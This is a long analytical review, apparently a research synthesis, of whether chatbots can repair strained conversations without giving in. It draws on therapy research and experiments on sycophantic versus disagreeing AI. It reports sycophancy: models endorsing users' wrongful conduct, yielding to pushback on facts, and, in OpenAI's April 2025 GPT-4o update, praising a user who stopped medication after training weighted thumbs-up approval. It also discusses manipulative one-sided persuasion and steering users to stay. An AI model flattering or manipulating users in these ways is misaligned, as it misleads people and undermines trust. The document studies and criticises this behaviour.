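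One difference may be what the two sides disagreed about. Another of the therapists' phrases was "I thought that's what you were saying", and clients are the authority on what they meant, whereas the man has no such authority on his bank's terms. Even so, if a chatbot opened every correction with a sympathetic clause, users would soon learn to expect a correction after it.

A conversation is easier to repair when the chatbot made the mistake. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a social chatbot that corrected its own misinformation kept more credibility than one corrected by an expert or a web page. All three corrections reduced false belief equally. But the experiment did not cover the harder case, in which the user is wrong and the chatbot has nothing to apologise for.

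Some AI researchers use "repair" in a different sense. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) proposes a score that grades the basis on which a model revises its position after a user pushes back. This helps separate capitulation from a sound change of mind. But the repair part of the score is undefined when a model doesn't revise its position, so it would miss the kind of repair that matters most here, in which the user's trust recovers and the model's answer stays the same.

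### Could a model learn it?

Even if disagreement causes visible strain and a model can repair it without changing its point, the model can learn to do so only if its trainers can tell good repairs from bad ones. The experts in Lee and colleagues' study disagreed about this. One thought sycophancy helps because people need validation, while another said two people agreeing with each other would not solve anything. Several wanted agreement early on and challenge later.

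If raters reward the most soothing reply, a model could learn to give in to users more tactfully. Simpler repairs, such as clearing up a misunderstanding or explaining the reason for a suggestion, are better candidates for training because a rater can at least check whether the explanation is right.

### Differences between a client and a user

A therapy client has usually agreed to work on something and expects some challenge along the way. Someone who asks a chatbot about credit card interest may want only an answer. In *From Alliance to Nexus*, Cadena, Walther and Brünahl (2026) argue that Bordin's three parts of the alliance don't really exist with current chatbots. In their view, the system mirrors the user's goals, the user merely complies with its suggestions, and the bond is only a perception of being aligned.

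They also claim that real agreement on goals requires some earlier challenge or disagreement. This seems too strong for everyday use, because a person who wants a recipe for lentil soup doesn't need to argue about it first. The claim fits much better if the man asks for help proving his girlfriend wrong, because a chatbot would be making a mistake by adopting that goal without question.

Therapy also continues from week to week, so a therapist can save a remark about the client's patterns for later, as the clinicians in Eubanks and colleagues' survey advised. A chatbot may never hear from the user again, so it can't put off telling him that the bank charges interest, though it can leave out unrequested remarks about how he treats his girlfriend. If he dislikes the answer, he can easily ask other chatbots until one agrees with him.

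A text chatbot lacks some of a therapist's tools. In the Super Bowl session, the therapist let an anxious silence pass before he spoke. A chatbot normally replies as soon as it receives a message, and a pause would look like a slow connection. Du and colleagues add that text-based systems have to rely on exclamation marks and emoticons where people would use their faces and voices.

After the silence, that therapist said he was hesitant to say anything. Disclosing one's own experience is one of the ten repair strategies in the 3RS, but a chatbot has no evident stake of its own to disclose. *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, a commentary on delusions and chatbots, makes the same point and concludes that this limits a model's capacity for a true alliance. As far as anyone can tell, a chatbot that said it was hurt would be making it up, so a therapist's reports of their own feelings do not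 carry over. Some metacommunication does, because a chatbot could still describe the conversation truthfully, for example by saying "You told me about a quarrel and I answered with a sum."

A chatbot can't repair every breach of trust. *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (2026) discusses cases where a company's update changes an AI companion's personality and the user feels betrayed. A friend who betrays a confidence can apologise and behave better afterwards, but here the company that made the change isn't part of the conversation, and the companion that could apologise had no control over it.

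### Facts, judgments and decisions

Motivational interviewing is least useful when a user is wrong about a fact because, as Fasce and colleagues state, the method does not include refutation. According to *Piloting short empathetic refutational interview modules in clinical training*, health workers have asked for specific training in dealing with vaccine misinformation.

*Correcting vaccine misinformation* describes an attempt to replicate a study in which corrections had strengthened false beliefs, and the effect did not reappear. Fear of this effect is a common reason for avoiding plain correction.

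The opening question from motivational interviewing is still worth keeping. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, people explained what they believed and why before the AI replied, so it could respond to their reasons. A single message written for each person worked about as well as a dialogue. A chatbot could ask the man why he thinks he pays no interest and learn that he has been looking at the wrong line of his statement. It should then tell him directly that he has the wrong line.

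When a user describes feeling criticised by his girlfriend, the chatbot should ask what she actually said, because it needs to know that before it can judge whether he was unfair to her. It can also acknowledge that he felt criticised without ruling that she was wrong to say what she did. But if he asks directly whether he was unfair, answering with another question would be evasive. The chatbot should give its view and say that this view depends on his account.

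Motivational interviewing suits the decision about his savings much better. A counsellor would ask what the savings are for and what it would be like to owe nothing.

### When someone is in danger

Drawing out a person's reasons takes time, and in an emergency there may not be enough. On the Dutch suicide helpline that Janssen and colleagues studied, a triage worker first checked whether it was safe to start a conversation. If visitors were seriously injured or would not keep some distance from lethal means, staff referred them to emergency services. Only the other visitors went on to a counsellor, regardless of which method the counsellor used.

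*Psychological Therapy in the Age of Large Language Models* warns that a reply can sound therapeutic and still reassure someone when the situation calls for urgency. This also applies to less emotional dangers. If someone is about to mix bleach with an acid cleaner, a chatbot should tell them not to before asking how they feel.

General chatbots are also less able than a helpline to follow up. *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner* points out that these chatbots cannot contact emergency services or check that someone is following a safety plan. In a crisis, a chatbot therefore has to be direct about the danger and try to get another person involved quickly.

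### The manipulation objection

People are more likely to act on opinions they voice themselves, according to *Motivational Interviewing*, an article on supporting people's autonomy. Suppose a chatbot has concluded that a man should use his savings to pay off his credit card. It asks what he would do with an extra $80 a month and how it would feel to be out of debt, but it never asks why he likes having money in the bank. After ten minutes, he has talked himself into using the savings.

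Black and Forsberg (2020), in *Ethical challenges in the Applications of Motivational Interviewing in HIV Care*, worry that drawing out only one side of a person's reasons can be manipulative. They define manipulation as deliberate conduct that infringes someone's autonomy by subverting their ability to decide. The one-sided approach may play down good reasons on the other side, so the person never properly weighs them.

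The values that motivational interviewing teaches may not prevent practitioners from steering people toward choices that are bad for them. Black and Forsberg imagine a bookmaker who uses the method to encourage a thrill-seeker to place risky bets. The bookmaker could claim to respect the gambler's autonomy, since the gambler wants the thrill. Requiring compassion would rule out the bookmaker's use of the method, but it would not stop a cancer doctor from encouraging another round of chemotherapy in the sincere but mistaken belief that it is in the patient's interest.

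William Miller and Stephen Rollnick argue that motivational interviewing cannot work unless the change fits the client's own goals or values. Black and Forsberg doubt this, because reinforcing any remark might influence behaviour, whether or not the remark reflects a core value. The argument would be weak even if it were true. If a man values both being free of debt and having something to fall back on, a chatbot could steer him either way and claim to be following his values.

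Another reply is that even skilled counsellors often fail to change people's behaviour, which suggests that the method doesn't overpower anyone. *Using motivational interviewing to facilitate death talk in end-of-life care* answers that some people's resistance doesn't prove that nobody was manipulated. The recorded sessions also suggest the steering is weak, but a counsellor steers one client at a time, while a popular chatbot could push millions of people in the same direction.

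Black and Forsberg are more persuasive when they concede that motivational interviewing may still be ethically better than the alternatives, such as usual care or doing nothing. A chatbot has another alternative, which is to say what it thinks and why. This may seem pushier than asking questions, but the user can see the argument and answer it.

### The retention objection

A diamond company once advertised for a motivational interviewer to help increase sales. In *Non-Ethical Practice of MI*, Miller and Rollnick responded that nobody should use the method to sell products or to get people to do something that benefits the provider.

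*When LLM Therapists Become Salespeople* (Kong and Moon, 2025) tested five models, now old, with similar requests. GPT-4o scored highest on a test of motivational interviewing knowledge, at 95 per cent. Yet all five models explained how to use the technique to sell diamonds, phones and other ordinary goods, mostly without warning. They refused more often when the product was alcohol or tobacco. Knowing the technique did not ensure that a model followed its ethics.

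A chatbot company's main product is the chatbot, so the company could use skill at repair as a sales technique. For example, a user who has had two wrong answers about her taxes might say she is going to ask an accountant. A smooth apology and well-judged validation might persuade her to stay, even though she would be better off with the accountant.

Private therapists also earn more when clients stay, so a financial interest does not by itself make repair unethical. But therapists have a professional duty to the client, and one expert in Lee and colleagues' study noted that a therapist can recognise when treatment isn't working and refer the client elsewhere. A chatbot company could imitate this by leaving return visits out of its training signal and counting a repair as successful if the user gets what she needs, even if she then leaves. Outsiders would have to check that the company did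 this, since it would be giving up revenue. Black and Forsberg likewise argue against leaving such ethical judgments to individual practitioners or institutions.

### What consent and openness would require

Users don't learn that a chatbot is steering them towards a goal by accepting its terms of service. For consent to mean much, the user would have to choose the goal, or at least know what it is before the chatbot starts drawing out reasons for it. In the savings example, the chatbot could disclose its view and let the user decline the discussion by saying, "I lean towards paying off the card, but there are reasons not to. Do you want to talk it through, or should I just give you the figures?"

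Openness would also require the chatbot to give its own view when asked, along with the best reasons against it. The company would have to disclose whether it trains or tests its models for continued use, and tell people before it changes a companion they are attached to. The chatbot should be able to give an urgent warning before any of this is done.

Costello and colleagues found that their AI was about as persuasive when people knew its aim, which suggests that a chatbot can be open about its aim without becoming less persuasive about facts. They did not test whether drawing out someone's own reasons still works once the person knows the purpose of the questions. If it doesn't, that would be some evidence for the objection that the technique is manipulative.

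### Is sycophancy like a therapist's withdrawal?

Therapists also appease clients, as Catherine Eubanks did during her months of tactful silence, and this can be a form of withdrawal by the therapist. A sycophantic chatbot outwardly does much the same thing, keeping the conversation pleasant while neither it nor the user deals with the problem.

Comparing AI sycophancy to a therapist's appeasement of a client helps identify the behaviour but doesn't explain it. A therapist appeases a particular client, often because something in the session has become uncomfortable. Du and colleagues describe AI sycophancy as a statistical tendency across all topics and users. A chatbot may agree with a false claim in the first message, before there is any relationship to protect.

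Therapists and chatbots also need different remedies. A trainee like Sam, who saw himself purse his lips on the tape, can learn to treat his discomfort as a warning. Nobody has shown that a chatbot has a similar feeling to notice, so developers have to look for the tendency in its replies and change the training that produced it. Eubanks could also repair the rupture by explaining truthfully why she had held back. If a chatbot said it had agreed in order to spare the user's feelings, it would be inventing a motive.

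Du and colleagues also contrast AI sycophancy, which happens in private, with human flattery, which often has an audience. That difference matters less here because therapy is also private. But a therapist may have a supervisor who watches recordings of sessions, and most chatbot conversations have no such check.

### One policy for all users

Even in therapy, not everyone needs repair work. In *Thinking Transtheoretically About Alliance and Rupture*, Sigal Zilcha-Mano and Christopher Muran propose that therapists sort patients into three types at intake. Patients with severe difficulties in relationships would get a treatment centred on rupture and repair. Those who cope but sometimes struggle would get it in addition to another treatment. Patients who generally get on well with others would get no repair work, because they should have few ruptures and a simple explanation should usually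 resolve those.

Zilcha-Mano and Muran acknowledge that nobody has tested the scheme directly, but it is still a good argument against training a chatbot to treat every objection as a sign that the user is hurt. Many people who say "That can't be right" about their card interest just want to see the calculation. *Alliance Rupture and Repair in Simulating Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Dialogues* (2026) makes the related point that the same response from a counsellor can affect two clients differently because they have different wishes and expectations.

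A chatbot shouldn't copy the practice of sorting people by personality type, though. One suggested intake interview asks patients for five stories about difficult moments with people close to them, which is far too much to ask of someone with a question about a credit card. Guessing a user's type from a few messages would be unreliable, and most users haven't agreed to a personality assessment.

A simpler approach would be to give every user a plain correction and a short reason first, and to do more only if the strain continues. If a man objects once to a correction about interest, the chatbot can show him the calculation. If he then says that everyone is always lecturing him, it can ask what he had hoped to get from the conversation. Its answer about interest should be the same as for a user who never objected.

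## Experiments on people who talk to agreeable or disagreeing AI

Several research groups have randomly assigned people to a chatbot that took their side or one that didn't. They then asked participants what they thought of the chatbot and whether it had changed their minds.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, began by measuring how readily 11 models endorsed users' conduct. The models included GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, and the messages came in three sets:

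- Ordinary requests for advice (3,027). People endorsed the asker's conduct 39 per cent of the time, and the models did so far more often.
- Posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly (2,000). The researchers chose only posts whose writers other readers had judged to be in the wrong. The models still took the writer's side 51 per cent of the time.
- Statements describing harmful conduct, such as forging a supervisor's signature (6,560). The models endorsed the conduct in 47 per cent of the replies that took a clear position.

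On average, the models endorsed users' conduct 49 per cent more often than people did. This figure appears to be a difference in percentage points across the first two sets, because people endorsed none of the Reddit posts and a percentage increase from zero can't be calculated.

One Reddit user hung a bag of rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The most popular human answer, according to the technology news site The Decoder, was that visitors should take their rubbish home when there are no bins. GPT-4o's reply described the intention to clean up as "commendable" and the lack of bins as unfortunate.

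These models are old, but newer ones behave similarly. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) sent 60 opening messages to 54 models from eight companies and found no clear change in sycophancy over time. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini questions with two possible answers and told it which one the user favoured. It picked the user's answer 72 to 80 per cent of the time, while an impartial model would average 50 per cent.

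### Taking sides in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, people imagined themselves in one of four disputes adapted from the Reddit posts, always as the person readers had judged to be in the wrong. Half read a reply that endorsed what they had done, and the rest read one that disapproved. The disapproving model had instructions to be critical but polite, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. In the third experiment, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns.

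The models usually endorsed users' actions indirectly and rarely said plainly "you were right". Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* gives the example of a user who had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. The model replied that his actions "seem to stem from a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics" of the relationship.

Afterwards, people rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising or changing their own behaviour. The table shows how much higher or lower the average rating was with the agreeable AI than with the disapproving one, on seven-point scales:

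| Experiment | People | Felt in the right | Willing to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with the reply's tone also varied | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with the reply's supposed source also varied | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The live chat was the closest to ordinary use and had the smallest effects, perhaps because people had long since made up their minds about their own quarrels. Still, the agreeable chatbot made them 25 per cent more certain that they were right and 10 per cent less willing to make amends. When people wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75 per cent of those who had met with disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had met with agreement.

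In the live chat, the disapproving chatbot may not have been more accurate than the agreeable one. It disapproved of people's conduct whatever they had done, and nobody had judged their quarrels independently. Some people may have done nothing wrong and still come away ready to apologise. The imagined disputes are better evidence that agreement misleads people, because outsiders had judged the person to be in the wrong.

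People nevertheless preferred the agreeable AI, though only modestly. They rated its replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, trusted it 6 to 9 per cent more, and said they were 13 per cent more likely to return to it with similar questions. In the live chat, the difference in intention to return was about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale.

Stanford University also reports that people rated both kinds of AI as equally objective. This suggests that users may not discount flattery, because agreement had more influence on people who thought its source was objective. Telling people that a human had written the reply made them trust it more but didn't change how much it swayed them.

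People can spot sycophancy when asked about it. In an experiment for *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated chatbots designed to be highly sycophantic as far more sycophantic than less sycophantic ones (d = 2.32, a very large effect for psychology). However, those chatbots may have been more blatantly sycophantic than one that describes two years of lying as an attempt to find the truth about a relationship.

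### Agreement compared with a neutral reply

Cheng and colleagues had no neutral chatbot for comparison, because people often took replies meant to be neutral as quiet approval. The gap in the table could therefore come from agreement making people surer of themselves, criticism making them less sure, or both.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did build a neutral version, with an editing step that removed any leftover approval from its replies. In one of their experiments, 1,099 people discussed conflict scenarios, and those who talked to a sycophantic AI blamed the other person no more than those who talked to the neutral one, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective. This raises the possibility that much of the gap Cheng and colleagues found came from the disapproving chatbot making people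 reconsider. It doesn't contradict their finding, because blaming someone else is different from feeling in the right oneself.

Conlon and Schwardmann compared AI advice with no advice. Their 1,500 participants worked through decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. People first said which way they were leaning, then chatted with an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one, or decided alone. The ordinary chatbot raised 63 per cent more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Yet it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. The more sycophantic chatbot did this less, but it didn't leave people further apart than deciding alone did. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82 per cent had expected the chatbot to drive people apart.

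Even a flattering chatbot can mention something a person hadn't thought of when deciding how to invest, and people did answer more accurately on tasks that had a correct answer. But in a quarrel, the chatbot has only the user's account. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the agreeable replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

### How much agreement people want

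In three experiments with 3,285 people, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that people chose chatbots that validated their views over ones that challenged them (*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*). The topics included gun control and abortion, according to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*. People saw the challenging chatbots as highly biased and the validating ones as unbiased, but the challenging chatbots made their views less extreme and less certain.

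Rathje and colleagues also found that a sycophantic chatbot's validation made the conversation enjoyable, while its one-sided choice of facts made people's views more extreme. If this holds more widely, a chatbot could give people both sides and still keep much of what they enjoy.

Many people do not prefer an AI that agrees with them. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try three unlabelled AIs, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, then choose one to continue with. The sycophantic AI was chosen by 54.6 per cent, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging AI were more likely to value its objectivity.

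People also don't seem to want more flattery than ordinary chatbots give them. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also slightly less willing to use it again, though the difference was marginally significant. Naveed and Fain found that neither of their sycophantic chatbots got better ratings than the same model without special instructions.

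Obvious flattery can reduce trust. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, assigned 224 people to a chatbot that was either complimentary or neutral, and that either moved its position towards theirs or kept it. Changing position made the complimentary chatbot seem less authentic and trustworthy, but made the neutral one seem more authentic and trustworthy, presumably because the change looked like the result of thinking. Users' trust may therefore be a poor way for developers to detect capitulation, because a chatbot could gain trust by giving in without compliments.

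### Arguing with people about conspiracy theories

People who prefer agreement may still be persuaded by an AI that disagrees with them. In the second of Costello and colleagues' experiments on conspiracy theories, 336 people went through a full dialogue in which an AI argued against their belief. Their average confidence in the theory fell from 80.5 to 65.9 on a 100-point scale, compared with a fall of 1.4 points among people who chatted about something unrelated. Of those who began by thinking the theory more likely true than false, 23 per cent ended up thinking it more likely false, compared with 1.5 per cent after an unrelated chat. In an earlier study by the same researchers, the change lasted at least two months.

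The AI didn't need to be especially friendly to change people's minds. When Costello and colleagues told it to inform people without trying to persuade them, it dropped most of its efforts to build rapport but kept its evidence, and belief fell about as much as before. Belief changed more in conversations where the AI used more evidence and expert sources, while rapport made no detectable difference. However, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, more than half the whole effect, so warmth may still help a little.

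The argument also had an effect on people with relatively low trust in AI. Costello and colleagues pooled this experiment with two earlier ones and estimated a drop of 10.7 points in this group. People the AI failed to persuade tended to complain that its replies lacked depth or evidence, or that it was biased. Better evidence could address the first complaint but would do less about the perceived bias.

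Few people dropped out of the second experiment. The share who gave no final rating was 5.1 per cent among those in the dialogue, 2.4 per cent among those who chatted about something else, and 0.8 per cent among those who read a single message. Because only 18 people left the dialogue, it is hard to tell whether the argument drove any of them away or they just lost patience with a longer task.

### A spoken argument about feminism

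Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, tested whether an AI could change opinions in spoken conversation. Before and after the experiment, they asked 616 people in Britain to rate, on a scale from 0 to 10, whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Three groups talked aloud with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes. For one group, the researchers told the model to maintain that feminism had not gone far enough. For another, they told it to maintain that feminism had gone too far, and for the third they gave it no position. A fourth group only recorded their own views.

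Compared with the fourth group, people moved 0.96 points towards "not far enough" when the model argued for that position, and 0.38 points towards "too far" when it argued the opposite. A model with no assigned position still moved them 0.37 points towards "not far enough". People who initially disagreed with the "not far enough" model moved more than those who agreed with it, though they also had more room to move.

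A second AI model then read the 452 transcripts and judged whether GPT-4o had been sycophantic. It found sycophancy in 98 per cent of the conversations without an assigned position and 87 per cent of those with one. People in sycophantic conversations felt that the AI was more in line with their views, found it more persuasive and were in a better mood. But their opinions changed no more or less than other people's.

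This comparison is weak because sycophancy wasn't randomly assigned. Good-natured people may have drawn more agreement from the model and also enjoyed the conversation more. Only about 40 conversations counted as free of sycophancy, too few to rule out a modest effect on opinion. The definition of sycophancy also included disagreement so softened that it effectively left the user's view unchallenged, which is hard to distinguish from tactful correction.

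Comparing the assigned positions is more informative. When people disagreed with the "not far enough" model, it addressed their stated reasons in 83 per cent of conversations. The "too far" model did so in only 25 per cent, and it hedged and changed the subject more often. It also changed fewer minds, yet people found the two models about equally persuasive, so a company that asked users how convincing its chatbot was would have missed the difference.

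### Warm words with the same verdict

One of Cheng and colleagues' experiments varied tone separately from agreement. Some replies were warm, informal and human-like, while others were neutral and machine-like. Tone made no significant difference to how right people thought they were or how willing they were to make amends, whether or not the reply agreed with them.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that changing a chatbot's style is unlikely to undo the harm of its agreement. The same result is encouraging for designing chatbots that disagree, because there was no sign that a friendly tone weakened the disapproving reply. Warmth may even have helped it, since the agreeable reply's advantage in moral trust, meaning belief in the AI's integrity, was smaller when the replies were warm. That was the only significant effect of tone among many tests, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies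 on it.

### Acknowledging the user first

A chatbot can also acknowledge a user's view before challenging it. Naveed and Fain tested something close to this with 200 people who discussed three policy questions, including whether a four-day working week should become standard. They gave the same model four sets of instructions:

- Objective: judge claims on their merits, stay respectful, and change position only for new evidence or a good reason.
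- Default: no special instructions.
- Soft: acknowledge the user's view before raising concerns, and disagree very gently.
- Hard: agree and validate, even at the expense of accuracy.

Although the objective version was instructed to be respectful, people rated it 3.66 out of five for respect, compared with 4.47 for the hard version. They were also less satisfied with it than with any other version, and trusted it less than the default. The soft version did about as well as the default on all three ratings.

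But the soft version gave in to pressure much more easily. In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly argued for wrong answers to factual questions. The objective version finished with the right answer 82 per cent of the time, the default 60 per cent, the soft version 45 per cent and the hard version 9 per cent. The soft version therefore gave in more often than the default, and its tact brought no extra approval.

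The soft instructions told the model to acknowledge the user's view, but they also told it to be agreeable, to look for reasons why the user might be right and to avoid direct criticism. Any of these other instructions could have weakened its answers, so the result doesn't show that acknowledging people makes a model give in. Naveed and Fain didn't test a version that acknowledges the user's view and then holds its position as firmly as the objective one, so they can't tell whether people disliked being contradicted or disliked how the objective version contradicted them.

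The objective version reduced people's confidence in 14 per cent of discussions, compared with 4 per cent for the default, though people changed their opinions about equally often with both. In a second study, 198 people got feedback on emails they had drafted. Those with the objective version added about 15 words on average, compared with 9 for the default, but their final emails were no better. The task was easy and left little to correct, so it was a poor test of the benefits of frank criticism.

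### Preachy replies

The evidence on preachiness is thinner. In the closest test, *Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026), 158 people imagined that they were about to do something inadvisable, such as buying a larger television or watering the garden with a hose. They clicked on a scripted message telling a chatbot what they were about to do, and the chatbot corrected them, though they hadn't asked for advice.

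It did so in one of three styles. The direct chatbot gave orders, such as "You should not eat a burger, fries, and coke." The polite one asked whether the person had considered a meal with more vegetables. The third seemed to let its disapproval slip and then correct itself, as in "Um, so you're planning to skip all those healthy... options".

The direct style provoked the most reactance and left people least inclined to follow the advice. The polite style did best on both measures, but people found it dull. The chatbot with the slips was between the two in persuasiveness. It surprised and amused people but also provoked some reactance.

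This fits the finding from therapy sessions that unwanted instruction makes clients less cooperative. However, people in the experiment only imagined the situation. The polite messages also sometimes gave a reason, such as better health, while the direct ones in the published examples gave only orders. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people resent a plain correction. A chatbot can tell a man that the minimum payment doesn't stop interest without telling him what to do.

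Politeness may not be the best remedy. Cox and colleagues cite a study in which people made a direct request and then added that the listener was free to refuse. Listeners found this less threatening than a polite request and complied more often. Cox and colleagues also cite an experiment in which impolite exercise robots made people work harder.

When Costello and colleagues told the AI to argue without evidence, it used stories and feelings instead. In 91 per cent of its opening messages, it made a moral appeal by asking people to think of those affected by the events in question, such as the victims of the 11 September attacks. Belief fell by only 3.8 points, compared with 10.9 for the usual dialogue. The lack of evidence probably explains most of that difference, so it can't be attributed to the moral appeals. None of these experiments properly tested preachiness, which would mean giving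 people the same correction and evidence with and without a moral comment.

### Saying you would return, and returning

Most of these studies measured people's willingness to come back by asking them, often minutes after a single conversation. Conlon and Schwardmann's measure was slightly better because participants' answers could affect which chatbot they got later. Naveed and Fain counted messages as well as ratings. People liked the objective version less than the default but exchanged about as many messages with it (3.57 and 3.38 per discussion), though the researchers were paying them to hold the discussion.

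Ibrahim and colleagues followed people for longer. They assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI were asked to have 12 conversations with it over three weeks about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting their sleep. About 84 per cent completed all 12, and the drop-out rate did not differ significantly between the three AIs. So a challenging AI need not drive people away within three weeks, at least when they are offered a $10 bonus for finishing.

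The people with the sycophantic AI consistently found it more helpful and felt better right after talking to it. They also felt more understood by it as the weeks went on. They were more inclined to act on its advice, which was more self-centred than advice from the other two AIs. They came closer to preferring their AI to friends and family for personal advice than people with the neutral AI did.

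Over the three weeks, though, their general mood was no better than that of people with the neutral or challenging AI. They were no humbler about their opinions than people with the neutral AI, and they felt no better understood by other people. They spent as much time with others but were slightly less satisfied with it, at 5.51 out of seven against 5.70. The difference is small and comes from an exploratory measure, but it is in the opposite direction from their ratings of the AI.

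Three weeks is too short to show whether anyone's friendships suffered. A study that pays its participants also can't show how many would have left the challenging AI for another chatbot if they had been free to do so. That is easier to observe when a company changes a product people already use.

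## What happened when deployed chatbots became more or less agreeable

OpenAI has made ChatGPT both more and less agreeable while hundreds of millions of people were using it. In April 2025, it released a version so agreeable that the company withdrew it within days. In August, it replaced its usual model with one that agreed less, then brought the old one back after users protested. OpenAI didn't design either change as an experiment on disagreement, but unlike participants in a paid study, these users had no reason to stay if they disliked the result.

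### The April 2025 update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Axios' *AI sycophancy* reports that Reddit users compared the replies it gave people who said they had stopped taking their medication, one of which included "I am so proud of you." Another user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot answered that it "has potential".

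When OpenAI trains a chat model, it scores the model's replies on several signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour replies that agree with them.

The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a simpler explanation in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. Drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, they report that OpenAI had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. The two accounts are compatible,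 but OpenAI does not describe retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would have shown how much that signal mattered.

### Why the launch tests missed it

OpenAI had good reason to release the update, judging by its usual measures. The model did well on the standard tests, and people seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares them with everyone else. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the new version's replies and were more likely to return daily.

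Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt "slightly off". OpenAI says nobody had explicitly asked them to check for sycophancy and that some were more worried about the model's tone. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss sycophancy. Whichever account is right, OpenAI's launch checks didn't include a sycophancy test, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI put its users' approval ahead of its testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

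The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test may have been right despite the backlash. If most people slightly preferred the flattering version and a minority hated it, it would still score higher on average while the minority posted many complaints on Reddit. People may also enjoy compliments for a few days and then tire of them. OpenAI published neither the size of the difference nor the length of the test, so outsiders can't tell which happened.

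OpenAI rolled ChatGPT back to its March version, but that was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said had made the chatbot too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

OpenAI then promised to add tests for sycophancy to its launch checks, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let personality problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good. In an earlier announcement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it admitted to focusing too much on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Measuring long-term satisfaction should catch flattery that people tire of, but it would miss cases like the man with the credit card, who might be satisfied for years with a chatbot that told him he was paying no interest.

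### The less agreeable replacement

GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025, validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian article in PCWPlus, reports OpenAI's own measurements. In targeted tests, the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5 per cent with GPT-4o to under 6 per cent. In early data from real use, sycophancy fell by 69 per cent among free users and 75 per cent among paying users.

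OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the same time. In *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, Willison (2025) notes that OpenAI gave no notice period and that old GPT-4o conversations reopened in GPT-5. The next day Altman told Reddit users, "ok, we hear you all on 4o," and promised to restore it for subscribers. By 12 August every paying user could choose it again.

Users revolted within hours when OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less agreeable, but this doesn't by itself show that people won't tolerate disagreement, because much else changed that week. In a post that Willison (2025) reproduced, Altman said that the system for choosing between models had broken down for part of the first day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI tweaks GPT-5 to make it ‘warmer and less annoying’* (2025) describes complaints on Reddit and elsewhere about shorter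 answers, slower replies and tighter message limits. Goldman's *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (2025) reports that some people had lost a model they treated as a therapist or partner, while developers complained about performance.

### What people missed about GPT-4o

The protest gathered under the hashtag #keep4o. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts that used it between August 2025 and March 2026, and had a language model sort them by the reasons people gave for keeping GPT-4o. About 23,000 posts gave a reason, and each could count towards two categories:

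| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Style and quality of its replies | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| Lack of an equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personal support and shared history | 11% |

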